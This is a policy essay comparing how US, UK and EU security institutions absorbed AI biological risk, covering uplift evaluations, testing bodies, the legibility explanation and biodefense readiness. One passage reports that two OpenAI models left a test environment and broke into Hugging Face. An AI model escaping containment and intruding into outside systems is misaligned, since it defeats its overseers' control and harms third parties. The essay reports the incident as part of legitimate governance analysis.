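# How US, UK and EU security institutions absorbed AI biological risk

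## AI biological risk and the three governments compared

AI biological risk is the risk that artificial intelligence helps someone cause serious harm, deliberately or accidentally, with a biological agent such as a virus, bacterium or toxin. Between 2022 and 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all came to treat it as a leading danger of advanced AI. Their agreement is a little surprising because their institutions differ so much. The US has a large biodefense establishment, meaning the money, laboratories and staff it uses to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks. The UK has a much smaller one. The EU has public health agencies and funds research, but its member states run their own defense and intelligence.

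The US and the EU have also chosen the same contractor. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity research group, announced in February that the European Commission had picked it to develop tests of whether AI models could help with biological threats. It had already won a US government contract for such tests.

The US, UK and EU governments have very different tools, yet they arrived at the same worry. One possible explanation is legibility, meaning that the danger fitted categories and routines that security agencies already had. Another is that the evidence was good. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the risk includes and how it is measured.

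### What the risk covers

The familiar case is a general-purpose chatbot that answers laboratory questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that grew out of the UK's 2023 AI summit, the relevant information is already on the internet, but a chatbot lets a novice find and understand it faster than searching alone would. Chatbots can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally learn in the laboratory. In one study the review cites, OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

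Developers train biological design models on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best known. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Bettelheim and Owens also describe a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

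Roughly speaking, a chatbot matters most to people with little training and a design model to people who already have plenty. That division is weakening because AI agents can plan a piece of work and operate specialist tools for the user, but it still causes trouble for lawmakers. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many tasks and be built into many other companies' products, and systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the wording ambiguous on whether a protein model qualifies. It argues that the providers of ESM3, a leading biological model, should have those duties, which would oblige them to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

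In both kinds of model, the useful and dangerous capabilities are largely the same. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher, who told the Financial Times that information used to help make a vaccine can also help "create a bioweapon". This makes it hard for outsiders to judge a user's intent. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in order to study it. Anthropic acknowledged that such users' intent is difficult to determine.

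Accidents belong in the definition too, although they get less attention. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman published in August 2026, distinguishes biosecurity, which aims to stop deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which manages accidents and errors. Sudarshan and Hersman argue that AI will bring more people into advanced biology and speed up their work. Some of the newcomers will be hobbyists or under-resourced laboratories that mean no harm but have no safety officer. Most assessments so far have looked only at deliberate misuse, so a government can take AI biological risk seriously and still neglect accidents.

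Governments usually treat AI biological risk as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the standard grouping of unconventional weapons. Within that group, biology worries people most. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026, and their top concern was biological threats that could start a pandemic, ahead of chemical attack.

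### Uplift and evaluation

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other help available, which usually means the internet. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access checks that a developer adds to prevent misuse.)

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and give them a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. They randomly assign half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and an AI model. Ten people in the internet group finish the task and fifteen in the AI group do, so the uplift is five percentage points. The same result could be reported as a 50% increase in the success rate, which sounds more alarming.

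It would be weak evidence in either form. With groups of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4 points of harm to about 14 points of help, so a model that had no effect could easily have produced the result.

Suppose the same invented model answers 90 of 100 written biology questions correctly. This test is also an evaluation, and a far cheaper one, but it does not measure uplift because it involves no human user and no comparison group.

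A lot of the disagreement about AI biological risk comes from the gap between what evaluations measure and the real-world risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, where AI helps someone produce a plan on paper, from "real uplift", where AI helps them do the work at the bench. Earlier studies had mostly tested plans. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has spent some 15 years in and around biodefense, wrote a preprint on how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk, which he introduces in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). This is a practical problem for officials, who even with a perfect uplift figure would have to guess how many people would try to cause harm and what else would stop them.

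### Who tests the models, and what they can compel

In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates biological risk from AI. It is a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new official name and its role, which is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center's dedicated chemical and biological team builds and runs such tests.

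CAISI cannot compel companies to cooperate. Leading companies work with it "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Even so, Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes agreements with those three companies that cover testing before release. A presidential order likewise asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

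In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the science department had one AI researcher in June 2023. Within a year, the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had tested publicly available models for chemical and biological capabilities, among others.

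AISI has no more legal power than CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and they think its access to unreleased models has been under threat. AISI still has access for now, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed in October that it was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. Members of Parliament want a firmer arrangement. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing on December 6, arguing that Britain could lose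 access to technology that companies develop abroad if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

The EU's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and technologists (European Commission, *European AI Office*). The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability in Europe and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people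 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is small for the task.

Of the three governments, the EU has the strongest legal powers over AI models and the least experience of biological weapons. It regulates a market of 27 countries but has no army, weapons laboratories or intelligence service of its own. The AI Act governs what companies may sell in that market and excludes AI for military, defense or national security purposes. The AI Office reflects this focus on the market, since its founding decision, on EUR-Lex, places it in the Commission directorate for communication networks, content and technology.

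The three testing bodies differ in which security agencies they can call on. CAISI's instructions tell it to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. AISI put the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. The AI Office has no equivalent agencies inside the EU institutions, so it buys expertise. The SecureBio contract came through a technical assistance tender won by a consortium under the research group FAR.AI. The consortium's task is to monitor how AI might widen access to CBRN threats.

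A regulator can also have legal powers and still not know what is happening. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. This was a cyber incident, and it happened just before the enforcement powers began, but an office without intelligence sources could well learn of a biological incident in the same way.

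### How much does AI add?

To cause mass harm with a biological agent, a person needs information, practical skill, materials and a means of delivery. AI clearly helps with information. Experts disagree about how much that help matters while the other three remain obstacles.

Sceptics put most weight on laboratory skill. Experiments often fail for reasons that written instructions do not capture, and carrying out a complex protocol is one of the main skills novices lack. The largest controlled trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gives the sceptics some support. Novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The paper suggests that some bench skills may be easier to show than to describe, and that written tests may overstate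 how much a chatbot helps a beginner.

Materials and delivery are separate obstacles, since advice alone doesn't give anyone a controlled pathogen. Sceptics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money and trained scientists, but its biological weapons program failed. The case can also suggest that the group might have done worse damage with a better adviser. Quite a few scientists consider existing protections adequate, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

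Others think it is a mistake to rely on attackers' lack of laboratory skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, draws on their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience. It argues that people now use "tacit knowledge" to mean any laboratory know-how, and that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. SecureBio holds government contracts for biological evaluations, so it has an interest in the question, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

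A reanalysis of the trial's transcripts is harder for the sceptics to answer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on this work by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, which found that the models had often given the participants wrong advice. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often. The disagreement seems to depend on why the novices failed. A better chatbot will not help them much if the problem was poor manual skill, but if it was bad advice, the reassuring result applies to the models of mid-2025 and may already be out of date. Repeating the trial with current models would do more to settle this question than further argument about the old trial.

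The size of the effect also depends on the task and the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though all the tasks were done at a computer. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can spot a bad answer. If so, trials with novices test the wrong group. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests this, because the company linked its cases to "state actors of concern", though it did not take them as a sign of imminent attack.

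In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 70% of security specialists said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures expert belief, which may rest on the same disputed studies everyone else is reading. The UK government acted without waiting for the laboratory evidence, and AISI was testing models for chemical and biological capabilities in April 2024, almost two years before the largest trial appeared.

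## The legibility explanation and what it predicts

The word "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how governments learn about the societies they rule. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott calls it "a central problem in statecraft". Early modern officials knew little about who lived in their territory, what those people owned or how much they grew. To find out, they introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers, which replaced differing local customs with records that an outsider could read.

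Scott gives a small example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work well for residents but would be useless to an ambulance dispatcher, especially as several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. On state maps the road is Route 77.

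His larger example is forestry. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, officials came to measure a forest by a single number, the revenue its timber would bring in each year. Their accounts left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and most of what villagers did in the woods. Foresters then planted new forests to suit the accounts, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. These gave steady yields for nearly a century before the soil wore out and the trees proved vulnerable to disease and storms.

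The legibility explanation is the claim that biological risk became prominent in AI policy because existing security institutions could readily recognize and handle it. This uses only part of Scott's idea. Scott mostly describes states remaking a society so that officials can read it, whereas in the case of AI biological risk, the categories already exist and the question is whether a new danger fits them. Legibility in this narrower sense is how well a danger fits the categories, measures and routines an institution already has.

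Legibility differs from severity, which is how much harm a danger would do, because even a severe danger can fit no agency's categories. It also differs from tractability, which is how far anyone can reduce the danger. A government may count road deaths precisely and still fail to prevent them. Legibility is also more stable than political salience, the attention that voters and politicians are paying at the moment, because an agency's categories usually last for years while attention can change in a week.

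Writers on AI safety also use "legible" in another sense. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it. A minister could fully understand a problem and still have no agency to assign it to.

The narrower definition risks circular reasoning, because once a government has set up a team to test AI models for biological dangers, those dangers will look like a natural fit for government. Anyone testing the explanation therefore has to look at institutional readiness, meaning the biodefense money, laboratories, legal mandates and staff cleared to see classified information that a government had before it took up AI biological risk.

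### The argument and its weak points

The explanation rests on four premises:

1. Agencies notice what their routines measure.
2. AI biological risk fits the routines of biodefense agencies.
3. Agencies that notice a risk press for action on it.
4. Their pressure raises the risk's policy prominence, which is the weight a government gives it in words, money, staff and binding rules.

Some of the best evidence that routines steer attention comes from nuclear war planning. The sociologist Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) asks why American planners became very good at predicting blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out fire damage. She traces the habit to the Second World War, when the Air Force's doctrine was to knock down particular targets with precise bombing. According to Karl Weick's 2005 review of the book, analysts built a routine that gave each structure a "vulnerability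 number" for blast, and they kept adjusting it as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs. Fire had no equivalent until the mid-1980s, although its effects appear to be two to five times greater than those of blast.

The physicist Peter Zimmerman has a simpler explanation, which is that the science was missing and the planners' routines had little to do with it. In his 2005 review of *Whole World on Fire*, he points out that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably until the 1980s, so planners used the numbers they had. They did know about fire, since Hans Bethe had published maps in Scientific American in 1950 comparing the effects of a 10-kiloton and a 10-megaton explosion.

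The routines help explain why the science was missing, which weakens this objection. Weick recounts that officials judged fire too unpredictable to be worth studying and spent the research money elsewhere, so it stayed unpredictable. Better calculations did not settle the matter either. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) refers to a 1992 decision not to rethink fire damage in the war plan, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Pentagon assessments have still covered only prompt effects such as blast and local fallout. Zimmerman is right about Bethe, though. Individuals can know about a danger for decades while their agency does nothing with the knowledge, so "notice" in the first premise has to mean that an agency incorporates the danger into its work.

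The claim that AI biological risk fits biodefense routines seems easy to defend. CBRN was a standard grouping long before chatbots, and both companies and regulators adopted it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares leading developers' safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic and Google. Both companies measured the danger by how far a model could help non-experts get and use CBRN weapons, much as guidance from NIST and the EU's AI Act did. The 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy also treats natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats as one category. Junaid Nabi, a scientist whom Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, complains that this confuses two different jobs, but the category is wide enough to cover AI without redrafting.

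Frank L. Smith III's *American Biodefense* (2014) seriously challenges the premise that biology is naturally legible to security institutions. It argues that the US military neglected research, equipment and doctrine for defense against biological weapons because these weapons did not fit the assumptions of an organization that thought mainly in terms of projectiles and explosives. The case supports Eden's general point that organizations neglect what their routines leave out, but it also means that the largest security institution in the world apparently found biology hard to understand.

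The explanation can still hold if it specifies the agencies it applies to. According to a review of Smith's book by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, civilian biodefense grew up after September 11, 2001, in the Department of Health and Human Services and other civilian agencies. Those agencies should have taken up AI biological risk readily, and a large defense budget is a poor measure of that readiness. The history also suggests that a political shock created much of the American readiness. Legibility may explain what happened from 2022 onward even if that legibility was a product of earlier salience.

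Even civilian biosecurity fits AI biological risk only partly. An essay in the online defense magazine War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI breaks the logic of American biodefense, because attackers could design threats to evade surveillance that targets natural pathogens. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that static lists are of limited use if people can design new organisms fairly easily. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that research oversight applies mainly to federally funded work and that responsibility for biological threats is spread across many agencies.

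These are good reasons to doubt that biodefense agencies can deal with AI biological risk, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could recognize it. A danger can match an agency's name even if most of the agency's tools don't work against it. That match may be enough to start absorption, the process by which an institution gives a new risk an owner, a budget, a test and a rule. Completing that process would take a better fit between the risk and the agency's tools than the critics describe.

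The third premise, that agencies press for action on what they notice, is less well supported. Specialists sometimes notice a new danger and decide it is exaggerated. Mauroni, who writes on defense against unconventional weapons, calls the concern about AI and biotechnology an overreaction, as his title makes clear. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released AI models, calls for subject experts to move "from the margins to the centre" of AI safety governance. Such a call would be odd in 2026 if biodefense specialists had led the response to AI biological risk.

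The usual explanation is that agencies want money and larger mandates, whatever their individual experts think, and a frightening new danger helps them get both. That is plausible, but another article in War on the Rocks argues that American budgets for unconventional weapons do not match the concern in national strategy documents. Either the agencies asked for little or they did not get what they asked for. The premise needs direct evidence that biodefense officials sought tests, funds or rules for AI before political leaders told them to. Without it, it remains possible that the officials only supplied expertise for a decision others had already made.

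The last premise assumes that agencies have a lot of influence over what governments care about. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that surprises matter more, because policymakers often respond only after a single model release or demonstration startles them. It cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses pushed cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda. Commenters on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* also doubt that leaders act on problems they understand. One notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the developer xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok.

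That contract is weak evidence here, because the legibility explanation predicts only that governments will give one risk more weight relative to others, not that they will stop AI development or shun careless companies. Surprises are a bigger problem for the explanation. A defender can reply that a surprise produces speeches and emergency meetings, but agencies determine whether anything remains a year later. If so, money, staff and binding rules test the explanation better than speeches do.

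Eden's history offers some support for this. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode worked out how to express fire damage through the vulnerability number that blast analysts already used. According to Weick, his model spread more widely in the targeting community, and to more senior levels, than earlier work on fire had, but then stalled amid budget cuts, staff turnover and a changing Soviet threat. Brode had also improved the physics, so the episode does not isolate the effect of fitting an existing routine. Still, it suggests that fitting a routine can get an institution to consider a danger without ensuring that it keeps doing so.

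Eden's findings are also difficult to apply to AI because biodefense agencies probably have less room to set priorities in that area than nuclear planners had in a secret system. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson criticized Eden for saying little about presidents and their nuclear policies, and she replied that presidential directives formally drive war planning but leave the military a great deal of autonomy. AI policy is newer and much more public, and presidents and prime ministers take a personal interest in it.

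### Predictions, and what would count against them

Eden studied one country. She asked historians about British planning but did not research it in the archives, and her conversations with retired Russian generals left her less certain. She calls comparison with other countries perhaps the most important and most difficult extension of her work. AI biological risk allows comparison across governments, risks and time.

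| Comparison | What the legibility explanation predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Across governments | The more biodefense readiness a government had, the larger the share of its AI risk effort that goes to biology. The order should be the US, then the UK, then the EU. | A less ready government gives biology an equal or larger share. |
| Across risks within one government | Risks that already had an agency rank above risks of similar seriousness that had none. | A risk with no agency ranks as high as biology, or a risk with a strong agency ranks low for no other clear reason. |
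| Over time | Biodefense agencies take up the risk first and prominence follows. Staff and budgets then outlast the headlines. | Prominence rises before those agencies are involved, or falls away once attention moves elsewhere. |

The prediction across governments is about shares of spending rather than totals, because a rich state may spend more on every danger. Wealth alone would put the US first in total spending, regardless of which dangers its agencies found easy to recognize. Even a perfect match on shares would be weak evidence, because three governments can be ranked in six ways and a random guess would be right one time in six.

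Comparing risks within one government avoids many of the differences between countries. The obvious contrast with biological risk is loss of control of advanced AI systems, for which no agency had a routine in 2022. Cyber risk is a less useful contrast because governments had large cyber agencies too, so its rise after Claude Mythos does not refute the legibility explanation. It would count against the explanation if biology lost money and staff as cyber rose, because routines are supposed to keep resources on a risk.

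Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the legibility explanation. No danger has a better-established bureaucracy in the US or the UK, so if legibility alone set priorities, AI help with nuclear weapons would rank at least as high as AI help with biological weapons, but it ranks lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that biological weapons have "taken centre stage" at AI safety summits, and attributes this to the relative ease of getting materials and the wide availability of information. It rates the nuclear and radiological risk from AI lower because the materials are so hard to obtain. Legibility can therefore explain at most part of the pattern. The defensible version of the explanation is that agencies amplify a risk once there is a credible case for it, and competing causes have to account for why the case seemed credible.

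The timing prediction is the hardest to test because it requires a record of who acted first. If documents showed that AI companies or a leader's office put biology on the agenda and called in the biodefense agencies afterward, the agencies might still have improved the resulting tests, but they would not have caused biology's prominence. The whole explanation would be in serious doubt if it also turned out that the least ready government gave biology the largest share and that risks without agencies were just as prominent.

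### A state with no biodefense agency

A hypothetical rich state has a capable digital ministry and ordinary hospitals, but no biodefense agency, weapons laboratory or cleared biologists. Its delegates attend every AI summit and bring home the same papers as the American and British delegates, including the 2025 safety report, which gives biological weapons a central place. AI companies send the state the same test results they send everyone else.

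If the legibility explanation is right, officials struggle to act on these papers. An official in the digital ministry reads that a model has reached a new level of biological capability, but has nobody to ask whether this matters. The health ministry, which deals with outbreaks and hospital beds, sends the file back. The national AI strategy includes a paragraph on biology, perhaps a prominent one copied from the summit declaration, but the government assigns no staff to the problem and runs no tests. Most of the effort goes to problems that existing offices can handle, such as privacy and consumer protection.

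Now suppose the state instead hires biologists, pays contractors to build tests and writes a rule on biological misuse. The shared papers would then have been enough to make biological risk prominent in a state that wasn't ready to deal with it, and the state would have paid for the expertise it lacked because it already believed in the danger. This would count against the legibility explanation. A defender could still reply that the state may have imported another country's categories along with the documents. Company frameworks and summit papers are already sorted into CBRN categories, possibly by security specialists in better-equipped countries.

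One way to test that reply is to imagine the same state receiving different summit papers, which put loss of control first and barely mention biology. If the state then puts loss of control first, it is following the papers, whichever country's agencies influenced them. Now imagine a second state, with a large biodefense agency, receiving the same altered papers. The legibility explanation predicts that this state will raise biological risk anyway, because its own officials will see the danger in the companies' test results. If it also follows the papers, its agency made no difference to its priorities.

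No real government matches either state. The EU, which has no weapons laboratories of its own, comes closest to the first. Its officials have read the same papers as their American and British counterparts and met them at the same summits, so the three governments are not independent cases. A similar level of concern in all three could come from shared reading as easily as from anything their agencies had in common.

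## How ready each government was for biological threats

The obvious baseline for institutional readiness, which has to predate governments' concern about AI, is 2022, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only that November. Five indicators cover most of what a government could have had by then:

- annual spending on biodefense
- laboratories that can safely handle the most dangerous pathogens, or that work on defense against biological weapons
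- cleared specialists, who may see classified weapons information
- a named lead agency that answers for the whole effort
- legal power over biological research or materials

A government can have some of these without the others. It can spend heavily with nobody in charge, or have strict laws on pathogens but hardly any weapons scientists.

### What each government spent

The American figure is the best documented, because Congress ordered the White House Office of Management and Budget to compile it. The office's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gives a total of $12.1 billion for fiscal year 2022 across 16 departments and agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 68% of it. The Department of Defense had 11%, only slightly more than USAID, the foreign aid agency. Homeland Security had $429 million, and the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories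 also design nuclear weapons, had $51 million.

This total excludes classified programs and emergency COVID-19 funding, although the Omicron wave still raised HHS's regular spending that year. The figure is approximate because agencies had to estimate how much of each broader program counted as biodefense.

The nearest UK equivalent is the "more than £1.5 billion" a year in the UK Government's *Dowden*, a press release that accompanied a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. The press release does not break the figure down by department. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pointed out that it was unclear whether the money was new. If none of it was, £1.5 billion is a reasonable estimate for 2022, but if some of it was, the UK was less ready that year than the figure suggests.

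The EU's main spender is the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), which the European Commission set up in September 2021. It had €1.3 billion for 2022 and €6 billion for 2022 to 2027, according to the European Commission's *European Health Union* (2022). More than €580 million of the 2022 money was for buying and stockpiling drugs, vaccines and equipment, and more than €300 million was for research. HERA planned to draw mainly on the EU's existing health, research and civil protection programs (HERA, 2022).

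HERA's budget excludes the EU's disease control center (ECDC), the Commission's science service (the Joint Research Centre), and all spending by the 27 national governments. Leaving out national spending is right for a comparison of governments, because the EU cannot direct national defense budgets.

| Indicator | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $12.1 billion (fiscal 2022) | Over £1.5 billion, or $1.9 billion (stated June 2023) | €1.3 billion, or $1.4 billion (HERA only, 2022) |
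| Spending per head | $36 | $27 | $3 |
| Share of economic output | 0.046% | 0.060% | 0.008% |
| Laboratories | Largest national concentration of high-containment laboratories, including Army and Homeland Security sites | Defense and public health laboratories at Porton Down, among others | No weapons-defense laboratory; member states have their own |
| Cleared specialists | No public count | No public count | No public count; mostly in national laboratories |
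| Lead agency | HHS coordinates, but other departments run their own parts | A Cabinet Office minister, but only from 2023 | HERA for medical supplies, ECDC for disease monitoring |
| Legal power | Registration of laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Controls on listed pathogens and on genetic modification | Health emergency and export rules, which member states largely carry out |

The conversions use rounded average exchange rates for 2022, $1.24 to the pound and $1.05 to the euro. That year the US had about 333 million people and a GDP of about $26 trillion, the UK had about 68 million people and a GDP of about £2.5 trillion, and the EU had about 447 million people and a GDP of about €16 trillion.

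In total, the US spent about six and a half times as much as the UK. It spent about a third more per head, but less as a share of output. The last comparison is uncertain because the British strategy covers plant pests, invasive species and antibiotic resistance as well as attacks and pandemics. If a little under a quarter of the UK's £1.5 billion went on things that the American total leaves out, the US would also have spent more as a share of output.

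The EU comes last by any measure. HERA's budget would have to be nearly six times larger to match US spending as a share of economic output, and adding the disease control center's budget would not come close to filling that gap. The legibility explanation predicts the order US, UK, EU. The evidence supports the EU's last place much more strongly than it supports a large American lead over the UK.

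It also matters which agencies hold the money. The four American agencies closest to security work (Defense, Homeland Security, Energy and the FBI) together had about $1.9 billion for biodefense, roughly what the UK spent on biological security of every kind. Even at the Pentagon, biodefense was not an obvious priority. According to AviationPros' *Congress Trims Funding for Pentagon ‘Chem-Bio’ Programs*, the budget for protecting troops from chemical and biological weapons grew more slowly than the Pentagon's budget as a whole. A separate biological program grew every year, from $203 million in 2020 to $229 million in 2022, but two specialists quoted in the article thought it should roughly double. This broadly fits Smith's history of military neglect.

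### Laboratories and the people in them

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is the highest level of containment, used for lethal, contagious pathogens with few or no effective treatments. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* lists 26 BSL-4 laboratories in Europe, including British ones, and 15 in North America. By this count alone, Europe looks readier than America, though both numbers include a few laboratories that were not yet running.

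The number of BSL-4 laboratories is a poor guide, though. Most of them worldwide do public health work, and only 13 of the 66 with known owners were primarily defense laboratories. About half were smaller than 200 square meters. The European total also covers many countries, whereas the US has the largest concentration of any single country, as Koblentz (2023) told Congress. The US had eight of the world's 15 BSL-4 laboratories equipped for work with infected animals. Comparing BSL-3 laboratories is barely possible because, according to CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, nobody has a comprehensive list of them.

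Two of the most important American laboratories are at Fort Detrick in Maryland. USAMRIID (2023), the Army's infectious disease institute, reports that it has worked on biodefense since 1969 and has the largest BSL-3 and BSL-4 facility in the country. Homeland Security's National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center studies emerging threats, supports intelligence assessments and does forensic work on biological samples. According to DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, it has more than 150 staff and capabilities that did not exist before the anthrax letters of 2001.

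Much of the rest also dates from the years after 2001. According to NIH, the federal medical research agency, an expert panel warned in 2002 that the country had too little high-containment space for biodefense research, and the government then paid for two national and 12 regional laboratories. But Homeland Security intended to close one post-2001 institution, its Fort Detrick center, until the House of Representatives restored the center's full $60 million budget in 2017, according to Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017). Institutions created after a shock can evidently lose their sponsors' support once the shock fades, so a country's readiness is not necessarily fixed.

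The British counterpart is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) at Porton Down in Wiltshire. Britain ended its chemical and biological weapons program in the 1950s. Since then, according to Dstl's *The truth about Porton Down*, the site has developed protection against such weapons, and it still makes very small quantities of agents to test its work. The UK's treaty declaration for 2010, which the National Academies reproduce, lists two Dstl BSL-4 laboratories totaling 335 square meters and a public health laboratory at the same location. These figures are old, but they give an idea of how compact the British establishment is, with much of the country's expertise on the most dangerous pathogens held at one site.

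The UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks, already had staff working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats before ChatGPT launched. At an international meeting in April 2022, seven months before the launch, its officials described this work and called such incidents unlikely but potentially catastrophic, according to notes that the Dutch Ministry of Health (2022) released.

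The number of cleared specialists is the hardest indicator to measure, because governments do not publish how many cleared biologists they employ and much of Porton Down's work is secret. Homeland Security's center, with about 150 people, not all of them scientists, suggests that these communities are small even in the US. A few dozen experts could significantly improve a government's ability to judge a new threat, but budget figures would not show whether it had them.

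In the EU, such people mostly work for member states. Germany's armed forces have a microbiology institute in Munich, and Sweden's defense research agency has a laboratory in Umeå. The Joint Research Centre gives the Commission technical advice and runs laboratories, but it has nothing like Porton Down. National governments were also behind the recent finding that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. They were the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands, according to the UK Government's 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*. EU institutions can benefit from national laboratories if the governments that run them choose to help, but have no power to direct their work.

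### Size and coordination

The US had more biodefense resources of almost every kind than the UK or the EU, but nobody ran them as a whole. HHS coordinated the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy through a committee chaired by its secretary, while Defense, Homeland Security and Agriculture kept their own programs. In *Biodefense* (2022), his February testimony to a Senate committee, Chris Currie called the result "a fragmented collection" of federal, state, local and private efforts designed for different purposes.

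Currie works for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Twenty-five of the 29 recommendations GAO had made on these problems were still open. Agencies had held many exercises but had not agreed on what capabilities the country needed for a major biological incident. Homeland Security's center for combining disease data lacked a clear purpose, and GAO had suggested abolishing it as one option. In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership in public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal programs.

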